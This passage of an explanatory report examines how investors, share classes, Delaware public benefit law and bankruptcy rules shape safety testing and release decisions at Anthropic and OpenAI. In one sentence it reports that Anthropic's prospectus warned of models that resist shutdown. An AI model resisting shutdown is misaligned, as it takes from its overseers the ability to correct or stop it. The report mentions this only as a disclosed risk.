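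In return, Anthropic must publish accounts every quarter and have an auditor check them every year. It must report certain major events, usually within four business days, and disclose what it pays its top executives. Directors and senior officers generally have two business days to report their own trades, so the public quickly learned that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had sold 830,000 shares for about $75 million on 27 November.

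Anthropic didn't have to publish any of this while it was private. The National Law Review reports that its table of contractual obligations was blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October. Outsiders learned of the full $895.4 billion only on 2 November, seventeen days before trading began.

The rules are meant to protect investors, so they don't cover everything that matters for safety. Much of what a company must disclose depends on whether it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A security breach that drove away large customers would almost certainly qualify, but a worrying result in an internal test of a new model might not. If a company hides something material or misleads investors about it, shareholders can sue for their losses.

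### Customers

Customers are the only large source of money that neither takes a share of the company nor expects repayment. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic also depends less on its largest customers than it did. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Business Today, while no customer supplied more than a tenth in the first nine months of 2026.

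Customers want models that are better or cheaper than a rival's, and Anthropic has warned that they might switch to open-source ones. When a customer who pays by use leaves, the revenue stops at once, and shareholders are likely to notice in the next quarterly report. A shareholder who loses confidence has to find a buyer for the shares, and Anthropic keeps the money it originally raised.

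## How investors can push against safety work

A lab that holds back a model for safety testing doesn't have to return its shareholders' money, but investors can still put pressure on it in five ways. They can use their votes and board seats, attach conditions to money they haven't yet paid, stay out of the next funding round, sell their shares, or sue. Selling shares lowers the price, which makes it more expensive to hire staff and borrow. The need to raise another round and keep up the share price can influence a lab even if no investor mentions safety.

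### Votes, board seats and unpaid money

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who can replace its chief executive. An investor with enough votes can therefore remove leaders who want to delay a release for safety work. Venture capital funds often take board seats, and they have a reason to favour risk. A fund with stakes in thirty start-ups expects many to fail and counts on one or two huge successes to cover the losses.

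Investors have little of this power at the largest safety-focused labs. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic mostly carry no votes, and in 2023 OpenAI's investors couldn't vote on the charity board that controlled the company. Microsoft later got an observer's seat on that board but had to give it up in 2024 because of antitrust concerns, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025).

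An investor can have more influence over a lab through money it has promised but not yet paid than through a vote. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who warns that venture capitalists who pay in stages can press a lab to give safety a lower priority. Suppose an investor has promised a lab $5 billion if the lab's annual revenue reaches $10 billion by December. If the lab spends three more months testing its next model, it may miss the target. It would then have to ask the investor to pay anyway, and the investor could ask for something in return. Most of the money Google has promised Anthropic also depends on milestones.

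### Pressure without an order

A hypothetical lab has $12 billion in cash and burns $1 billion a month. It plans to release a model now and open a funding round in three months, when it will have good sales figures and $9 billion left. Its safety team asks for three more months of testing. If the lab agrees, it must either open the round on schedule without the sales figures or wait another three months, when it will have only $6 billion left.

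Investors who see slower growth and less cash will probably offer a lower price. If they value the lab at $200 billion instead of $300 billion, it must sell a 7.5% stake to raise $15 billion, instead of 5%. The investors may never learn that the safety team asked for more time. But the lab's executives can do this calculation before they decide how long to test, and it gives them a reason to settle for one month.

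A fall in the share price has a similar effect, because it makes staff more expensive to keep. Borrowing can also become more expensive. If Anthropic had issued all $42 billion of the notes it can sell to Broadcom, missing its revenue targets would raise the interest rate from 9% to 13%, costing it another $1.68 billion a year. The higher rate would apply even if Anthropic had missed the targets because it was testing a model.

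*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with large shareholdings. An employee who receives only a salary has good reason to prefer a stable company, because they earn nothing extra if its value doubles but may lose their job if it fails. An employee who also holds shares gains a lot if a risky plan succeeds. Unlike most shareholders, employees and compute suppliers can also stop a lab from working.

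### Lawsuits by shareholders

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit. At the November offer price, about 24,000 Anthropic shares were worth $2 million, which means many funds and early employees could qualify.

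Investors would probably lose a suit over a safety delay. Delaware courts generally don't second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. There has been very little public litigation over the purpose of such companies. People who own no shares can't bring this kind of claim, so directors have more to fear from an investor who thinks they were too cautious than from a member of the public who thinks they were reckless.

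Shareholders have a stronger case when a company misleads them. If a lab promised a model for March after its own tests showed it couldn't safely release one, investors who bought shares because of that promise might sue. The lab could avoid this by announcing the delay, so the risk of a suit is mainly a reason to be honest about delays.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned investors in its 335-page prospectus about models that resist shutdown and possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A shareholder would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had hidden those dangers.

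### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the charity board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive because he was "not consistently candid" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). According to Fried and Reiter, safety was apparently part of the reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

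Outside investors couldn't vote the directors out, but they had been preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg reported that investors were pulling out of those purchases and considering valuing their stakes in OpenAI at zero.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees and was central to the negotiations to bring Altman back. It could also put pressure on the board through its servers and the money it had yet to hand over. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without Microsoft's servers, and Semafor reported the day after Altman's dismissal that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft was investing. But the job offers alone may have been enough pressure, because they allowed the staff to leave together and continue their work elsewhere.

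About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to go to Microsoft. Many had a lot of money at stake. When the share sale finally closed in February 2024, Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, bought their shares at an $80 billion valuation, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price would have been worth roughly $2.8 million in the sale, or close to nothing if nearly everyone had left.

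These reactions reinforced each other. The investors' retreat put the employees' payout at risk, and the employees' threat to leave gave investors more reason to write off their shares. The board still had the legal power to keep Altman out, but it might have been left running a company with almost no employees.

The outcome may also have made OpenAI less safe. Several of its most safety-minded researchers, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter therefore argue that a board with power over investors can do too much as well as too little. They say OpenAI's directors endangered the investors' money and set back their own mission.

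### SoftBank's conditional investment

Sixteen months later, OpenAI agreed to change its structure by a deadline or lose $20 billion. The Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed on 31 March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives these terms:

| Payment | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it didn't |
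|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

OpenAI had until the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", the rules for who receives its profits and in what order. OpenAI had capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their money so that the charity would receive anything above that. SoftBank wanted preferred shares in a new company instead.

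OpenAI already had another deadline. PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had promised to return the money investors put into its autumn 2024 round if it didn't restructure within two years. To restructure, it needed approval from Microsoft and California's attorney general. Either could ask for more as the deadline approached, because OpenAI stood to lose so much by missing it.

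SoftBank's board approved the final $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI on condition that the restructuring went through, according to a report in The Information cited by Verdict (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. SoftBank paid the money on 26 December, after paying $7.5 billion in April, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors contributed $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion.

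The condition probably didn't cause the restructuring, because OpenAI had announced its plan in December 2024, three months before the deal. But with the condition in place, OpenAI would have had to find $20 billion elsewhere if a safety review had led it to keep the profit cap.

Investors did not get everything they might have wanted, because the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints all the company's directors and can block its actions on safety grounds. SoftBank paid in full anyway, as its published condition was about how profits were divided and did not require the charity to give up control.

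SoftBank's next investment gave it less influence over OpenAI's plans. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes another $30 billion, subject only to "customary closing conditions". SoftBank paid the first $10 billion on 1 April and planned to pay the rest in equal parts on 1 July and 1 October, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). The payments depended on dates, not on revenue or new models, so OpenAI could delay a release without missing a target. But SoftBank borrowed the first $10 billion, so the arrangement relied on SoftBank's lenders.

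### OpenAI's unfinished round

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by late October it had cut its target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» تواجه صعوبة في جمع 20 مليار دولار* reports that OpenAI completed a first part of the round, worth about $11 billion, on 6 November. Exame (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on 1 December that OpenAI had extended the deadline and was still looking for the rest.

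Raising $30 billion would have meant selling about 2.1% of the company at the original price and 2.4% at $1.25 trillion, a small additional cost to existing shareholders. OpenAI's harder problem was finding enough investors willing to buy at all.

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* gives the fullest account of their reasons. Some thought the valuation was too high for a company losing so much money, especially compared with Anthropic. Some disliked how OpenAI had presented the lower price as a benefit to them. Critics also doubted its non-binding spending commitments and found its annualised figures unclear. Investors worried about returns on AI spending in general, and shares in Google, Meta and Nvidia had fallen.

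OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue had grown more than 70% in the third quarter. It expected revenue of $105 billion in 2027, compared with $35 billion in 2026. Investors were also still backing the company. It had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of about $852 billion, and buyers in November were accepting a valuation 47% higher.

Still, OpenAI will have to keep raising money. A July presentation to investors forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to Xataka (2026). At the expected 2026 burn rate of about $45 billion a year, the $11 billion from November would last around three months. A lab in that position has less freedom to delay a profitable model than one that can cover its own costs.

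OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. It had filed confidentially in June, but on 12 September Altman ruled out listing in 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026) quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment" to list. He also said that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027.

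Altman may have meant this, since a listed OpenAI would have to explain every costly delay to shareholders. But OpenAI also had business reasons to wait. In August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had reportedly told staff that a listing was likely in 2027, or sooner if the business kept improving. Altman announced the postponement two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, so Anthropic's listing can't have caused the original decision, although TechCentral.ie presents it as the cause.

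### Amoral drift

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, offer a theory of why a company might lose its social aims even when many of its shareholders share them. They assume that people care about the harm a company does only when they feel responsible for the decision. Such a shareholder votes for the safer, or "clean", option when

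profit from clean > profit from dirty − λ × damage to others

where λ is the weight the shareholder gives to that damage, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a lab would make $10 billion by releasing a model now and $8 billion by testing it further, but an early release would do $5 billion of damage to other people. Society is better off with the delay, because its net benefit is $8 billion rather than $5 billion. A shareholder votes for the delay if λ, the weight they give to damage to others relative to the lab's profit, is above 0.4.

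Now a bidder offers to buy the lab and release the model at once. The bidder can pay up to $10 billion for a company that would be worth $8 billion under its cautious policy. A small shareholder with $8,000 of shares could get as much as $10,000 for them, and knows that one person's refusal will hardly affect the outcome. Someone who would have voted for the delay may therefore sell to the bidder. Directors who foresee this and want to keep control may choose the early release themselves. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift".

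The argument depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. According to ProMarket, companies drift if shareholders judge an action only by its consequences and nothing prevents hostile takeovers. A shareholder who followed Kant's rule of acting only as everyone should act might refuse a takeover bid, even if refusing didn't change the outcome.

Takeovers explain little of what happens at Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation make a takeover difficult. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, and Altman rejected the offer at once. Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied amoral drift to AI companies, thinks their need for huge investments matters more. He argues that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive".

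Competition for capital could pull a lab away from safety work even if investors never take control of it. If investors value a fast lab at $300 billion and a cautious one at $200 billion, selling a 5% stake raises $15 billion for the fast lab and $10 billion for the cautious one. The fast lab can then buy more compute, train a stronger model and raise even more money the next year. The cautious lab has to copy the fast one, find investors who will accept lower returns, or fall behind.

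This is a plausible account of which way money pushes a lab, but it doesn't predict how far or how quickly the lab will move. It is also hard to disprove, because if a lab doesn't cut its safety work, a supporter can say that the drift hasn't happened yet. The theory would be more useful if it predicted which safety measures a lab would give up first.

### Why investors might want caution

Some safety work helps a lab sell its models. A business that lets an AI system change its software or handle its records could lose a lot of money if the system deletes files or leaks data, so it may pay more for a reliable one. Investors in Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, therefore have good reason to want tests for such failures. But these customers gain much less from a test of whether the model could help a stranger build a biological weapon, and protecting customers is only part of what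 a safety-focused lab says it is trying to do.

A serious accident could also destroy the lab's value. Anthropic's prospectus warns that people harmed by its models could sue and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Shareholders therefore have a reason to prevent accidents. But they can lose no more than their shares, while the damage to everyone else could be much larger.

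Suppose an early release would earn a lab worth $1.1 trillion an extra $2 billion, but the release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that makes the lab worthless and does $5 trillion of damage to others. The shareholders' expected loss from an accident is $1.1 billion, so on average they still gain from releasing early. The expected damage to everyone else is $5 billion.

Investors who own a little of everything may reach a different answer. If half of that $5 trillion fell on other listed companies, an index fund that owned the same share of all of them would count another $2.5 billion of expected losses. Adding the expected loss on the lab brings the total to $3.6 billion, which is more than the gain, so the fund's investors would be better off if the lab waited. But the fund may also own shares in every competing lab, and its managers may have little time to study any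 one model.

Some shareholders do ask companies to be careful. Trinity Church, a New York church that owned Walmart shares, tried to put forward a shareholder proposal that would have required the board to oversee sales of especially dangerous products, such as high-capacity gun magazines. A court let Walmart leave the proposal off the ballot. Investors in AI labs may also treat a delay as good news, as when Anthropic's shares rose after it announced one.

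Lenders could write loan terms that encourage caution. One proposal, known as FLY paper, is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon their social mission. Another is a bond that the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Either would cost shareholders money if the company weakened its mission. But as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, a lab would have to find lenders who accept a lower return, and there may be far too few of them to pay for frontier models. Somebody would also have to decide whether the lab had become less safe.

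### Documented pressure, inference and coincidence

The best evidence of pressure comes from Microsoft's job offers, the investors' retreat from the staff share sale, and the $20 billion that depended on OpenAI's restructuring. In each case, people with money in OpenAI made it harder for the company to do something they opposed. No investor asked OpenAI to skip a safety test in any of these episodes. The disputes were about who should run the company, in 2023, and who should receive its profits, in 2025.

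The pending share sale may have helped bring OpenAI's staff to Altman's side, but we can't tell from the number of signatures how much it mattered. Employees had other possible reasons to sign. The board had explained very little, many employees admired Altman, and some may have been afraid to be among the few who didn't sign.

The effect of the next funding round on safety testing is also an inference. Executives who cut a test from six weeks to four because they need to raise money will probably say that four weeks are enough, and may believe it. This pressure would leave few documents, so their absence is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Better evidence that it does would be a lab repeatedly shortening its tests just before funding rounds but not at other times.

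So far, only timing links OpenAI's safety pauses to its unfinished funding round. OpenAI announced a pause in some training in August 2026, and the Associated Press reported a wider one in September, the month the fundraising began. The same autumn, technology shares fell and Anthropic raised more than $100 billion, partly from investors who might otherwise have bought into OpenAI. Investors who hesitated cited OpenAI's valuation and losses, and the press reports don't quote any who blamed the pauses.

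## Charters, trusts and share classes that protect safety work

An investor who wants a lab to release models faster can withhold money, but needs votes to replace the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised very large sums without giving investors control of their boards. Both are also public benefit corporations.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, or founding document. The statute doesn't set weights for these, so a board could say it had balanced them whether it spent 2% or 30% of the company's compute on safety.

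The same section extends the courts' usual deference to careful directors without a conflict of interest, so they break this duty only if they choose something that nobody of sound judgement would approve. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone build a weapon, and a three-month delay would cost $3 billion. Directors who study the tests can lawfully delay the model, but they can probably also lawfully release it with extra filters, because the law permits safety spending without requiring it.

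Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balance only if they own enough shares. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach it, so a campaign group could buy enough shares to sue and argue that the directors had been reckless. The court would judge the directors by the same lenient test it would use if an investor argued that they had been too cautious. People who own no shares but are harmed by a model can still bring ordinary injury claims.

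A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its public benefit purpose at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. The company can also give up the status if its board proposes the change and shareholders approve it. Since 2020, approval has taken only an ordinary majority of the votes, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The protection the status gives therefore depends mostly on who chooses the board.

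### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The table follows Anthropic's October prospectus. Founder LLC is a company whose members are the seven founders.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, staff, founders | one per share on general matters | yes |
| N | mainly strategic investors | none, except where the law requires | yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes four of the seven directors | no |
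| F (one share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | no |
| E | employees other than the founders | a few specified matters | no |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, the trust could elect one of the company's five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising milestones. Investors could therefore lose the power to choose most of the board sooner if Anthropic raised more money.

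According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first confidential draft of the prospectus had no Class F share for the founders, and a later amendment added it. Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* explains that the share's voting weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues new voting shares, so it always carries 50.1% of the vote.

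Each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority forms, the Class F vote is generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Each founder also owns ordinary shares with 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. Added to the Class F vote, these give the seven about 61% if they all vote together.

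The Class F share has no expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

They still couldn't replace those directors all at once. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, a design that slows hostile takeovers.

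The seven suppliers that invested alongside the November listing received about 313.3 million Class N shares, according to NTV's *Anthropic'ten ilk halka arzda 1 milyar 127 milyon hisse satışı* (2026). If Google sold some of its shares to an unconnected pension fund, the fund would generally get voting rights, but the founders would keep their 50.1%.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors who would weigh profit against public benefit at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. Shareholders can remove ordinary directors for caution that costs the company money. Trustees who own no shares lose nothing when the share price falls, so they have less reason to punish directors for it.

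Anthropic also wanted to avoid OpenAI's original arrangement, in which a charity's directors controlled the business and had no duty to make money for the business's investors. After OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's directors, including any elected by the trust, must consider shareholders' returns.

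Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust. She said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the company wanted stability, but she could still imagine a similar crisis there.

Anthropic justifies the founders' voting share by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that their votes also make an unwanted merger or takeover harder.

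The argument for the founders' voting power is weaker than the one for the trust. The founders own billions of dollars' worth of shares, so they have the financial interest that Anthropic didn't want its trustees to have. They may still be the best people to resist a takeover, since they have worked on AI safety for years and have pledged most of their shares to charity. But if they were tempted to release a model too early, their votes would not stop them.

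### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's critics noticed early that shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the lawyers, who described this power as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. How serious the weakness was depended on how large a majority of shareholders was needed to make a change.

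The charter in force before the listing made the trust's powers hard to change. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post that examines the document, there were two ways to change them. One required 85% of the general votes, excluding the trust's own. The other required separate votes by different groups of shareholders, including 75% of the voting preferred shares outside the first series. Either way, 75% of the board also had to agree. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to vote for the change.

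The post concluded that Anthropic couldn't otherwise disempower the trust while the Class T share existed, and that only the trust could choose to convert that share. Anthropic also had to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying at least half of all votes. The post favored applying that rule from 2%, since someone could gain a lot of influence without ever buying half the votes.

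Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing Anthropic's founders and staff, now that the company is listed, to overrule the trust if they act together. Investors held the decisive votes under the old charter, but on this reading Anthropic could change the trust's powers without the investors' votes.

That protects the trust from shareholders who want faster growth, but less so from a popular chief executive. Employees may care more about safety than a typical investor does, but they also hold shares and depend on the founders for their jobs.

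### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group in October 2025. The charity that had controlled it, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if their value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation can appoint the company's directors and remove them at any time. This power comes from special governance rights, so selling new shares to investors doesn't weaken it.

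The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the restructuring because they supervise charities. They let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' profits.
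- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including stopping the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see its safety information.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

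The first condition goes further than section 365, which requires Anthropic's directors to give shareholders' financial interests some weight even when a model might be dangerous. OpenAI's directors must give those interests no weight in such cases. OpenAI has also made its promises to public officials, who can go to court if the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose.

The Foundation and the company are less separate than this suggests. When the restructuring closed, everyone on the Foundation's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Directors who approve a release at the company would mostly be reviewing their own decisions at the Foundation. They also decide what counts as a safety question, which determines when they have to ignore profit.

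### When shareholders demand a release

Suppose Anthropic's board refuses to release a finished model because it thinks the model is unsafe. The share price falls by a third, and nearly every outside shareholder wants the model released. They can propose a resolution, but it would normally be only advisory, because the directors manage the company under Delaware law. It would also fail if the founders opposed it, because the Class A shares they don't own carry about 39% of the vote.

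The shareholders couldn't remove the trust's four directors, and the founders' votes would decide who filled the other three seats. If the shareholders sued, they would have to show that no sensible person could have chosen the delay. The prospectus had also warned them that the public benefit purpose could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports.

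OpenAI's shareholders would do no better, since the Foundation chooses every director. The two structures differ more if directors start to give in. OpenAI's safety committee could still stop the release, but Anthropic's trust could only replace its directors, and the model might be on sale before the new ones had read the test results.

### When the founders and the trust disagree

Suppose Anthropic's trustees decide that Dario Amodei is releasing models too fast, and the other founders support him. The trust can't dismiss him, as an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023. It can raise the matter with its four directors, who can outvote the other three and appoint a new chief executive. The trust can't order them to, because directors have to use their own judgement. If they refuse, it can replace them with people more likely to agree.

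The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them here, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's directors. Their main formal defence is to overrule the trust with the employees' help. Delaware law normally requires a board to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, so the trust's four directors could block an override made by charter amendment. The founders would be in a much stronger position if they and the employees could override the trust without the board's approval.

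They may not need one, because if most of the staff threatened to leave with Amodei, as OpenAI's did with Altman, the trustees would have to decide whether a safer chief executive was worth the loss of so many researchers. The trust is probably better suited to slow decisions, such as choosing directors who will press the founders for years, than to a sudden dismissal. The founders have some influence even over the choice of directors. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee because the trust controls most of the board, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL.

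The founders might instead want to hold back a model that the trust's four directors thought was safe enough to sell. The directors could outvote them, and the Class F share couldn't reverse the decision, although the founders could resign in protest.

The OpenAI Foundation could remove Altman from the company's board and choose directors willing to replace him as chief executive. But he and most of the company's other directors also sit on the Foundation's board, so a serious dispute would begin within one small group, much as it did in 2023.

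### When a lab nears insolvency

A lab that is running out of money must also deal with its creditors. Delaware's Supreme Court set out their rights in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007). The foundation held radio spectrum licences, and a company called Clearwire had agreed to acquire rights to them. When Clearwire ran short of money, the foundation sued three Clearwire directors who worked for Goldman Sachs, claiming that they had run the failing company for Goldman's benefit.

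The court ruled that creditors can't sue directors directly for breaching their duties, whether the company is insolvent or only close to it. Until it is insolvent, the directors must keep working for the company and its shareholders. Once it is insolvent, creditors can sue on the company's behalf, but any damages go to the company.

A public benefit corporation in difficulty therefore doesn't have to abandon its purpose when a creditor objects. Its directors could keep a safety team while cutting sales staff, as long as they had considered the consequences carefully. They could also consider creditors' interests, since the company's decisions affect them. Creditors would still have plenty of influence through their contracts. A lender could refuse to extend a loan, and an unpaid compute supplier might be able to cut off service.

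If the lab couldn't reach an agreement with its creditors, it might file for Chapter 11, the US process for reorganising a company under court supervision. Management usually stays in charge while a legal freeze stops creditors from collecting. The lab can cancel contracts that both sides still have to perform, which would probably include take-or-pay contracts for compute. The supplier can then claim damages, but usually has to share whatever money is available with the other unsecured creditors.

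If Anthropic went bankrupt, its strategic investors Google, Amazon and Microsoft might be among its largest creditors, with votes on how to reorganise it, and might also want to buy its models. Competition law could stop one of them from buying the models, but it wouldn't stop them from voting as creditors.

If creditors aren't going to be paid in full, a reorganisation plan usually cancels the existing shares and gives the company to the creditors, unless they agree to something else. The plan would probably cancel the Class T and Class F shares too. The new owners could keep the trust if they thought it made Claude more valuable, but they would have little reason to keep a body that could overrule them.

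Chapter 11 would also make it hard to rebuild the old structure. A reorganised company's charter must bar it from issuing non-voting shares and divide votes appropriately among its share classes. The way it chooses directors must be consistent with the interests of creditors and shareholders and with public policy. A court might accept a new trust on those terms if the creditors wanted one, but would be unlikely to impose one on them.

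### Whether the purpose binds a sale in bankruptcy

Suppose an insolvent lab puts its models up for auction. One bidder offers $40 billion and promises to keep the safety team and the existing limits on use. Another offers $50 billion but makes no promises. The table shows how much each party would lose, in billions of dollars, if the lower bid won.

| Lab's debts | Bid accepted | Creditors receive | Shareholders receive |
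|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40, with safety promises | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 50, without promises | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 40, with safety promises | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 50, without promises | 30 | 20 |

If the lab owes $30 billion, its creditors are paid in full either way. The $10 billion comes from shareholders, who bought shares in a company that was allowed to put its purpose ahead of their returns. If it owes $60 billion, the $10 billion comes from creditors, who never agreed to pay for that purpose and would almost certainly object.

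A bankruptcy court has to approve a sale like this and looks for a sound business reason. The seller is supposed to get the highest or otherwise best offer for its creditors, and a court may decide that a lower bid is best if it is more certain to go through. A lab could also argue that federal law requires companies in Chapter 11 to operate under state law, including the duty to balance. But section 365 gives the public purpose no fixed weight, so directors could comply with it and still take the higher bid.

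The Bankruptcy Code explicitly protects some interests, but it has no equivalent protection for a promise not to sell a dangerous model to a careless buyer. If a company's privacy policy forbids selling customers' personal data, the court may need an independent ombudsman's report before it allows the sale. A nonprofit must follow state charity law when it transfers its property, but a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company, so that rule probably doesn't apply to it.

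Courts have decided very few cases about public benefit corporations in bankruptcy. The company's public benefit purpose probably lets directors choose a careful bidder if creditors will be paid anyway, but doesn't bind the sale if they won't be. A buyer of the models wouldn't have to follow the old company's charter. The US government could still block a foreign buyer on national security grounds.

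OpenAI's business would face much the same rules, and the Foundation, as a shareholder, would rank behind the company's creditors. One advantage is that creditors can't force a charity into bankruptcy, so the Foundation could survive the company's failure. Another is that the freeze on creditors' claims generally doesn't stop state officials from enforcing the law, so the attorneys general could try to hold OpenAI to its safety commitments during a sale. It is much less clear whether they could make a buyer accept those commitments.

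### Whether the trust is an AI safety body

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, made his career in global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute.

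The trust's mandate is broad too. The trust is meant to help ensure that Anthropic "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation", and those goals include making money. Trustees could claim to be fulfilling this mandate whether they wanted faster releases or a stop to training new models.

Anthropic says its trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They don't need to run safety tests themselves, because their main task is to choose good directors. The head of a drug company may be well suited to asking whether a product is safe enough to sell, but drug companies have decades of agreed trial methods and a regulator that can reject their evidence. A director at Anthropic has to judge newer tests, mostly designed by the company that wants to release the model.

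OpenAI's arrangement is better on this point. Kolter is a professor of machine learning, and his committee can stop a release without replacing anyone. Anthropic's trust receives advance notice of certain major board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, but it has no comparable power over releases. If the trust had its own technical staff and a right to see test results before each release, it could at least challenge management's account of the risks.

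The trustees' knowledge of AI will matter more as the founders leave. If the Class F share ends while the Class T share remains, the trust will still choose most of the board, but the seven founders, who have spent years working on AI safety, will no longer hold most of the other votes.

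## What safety work and delay cost a lab

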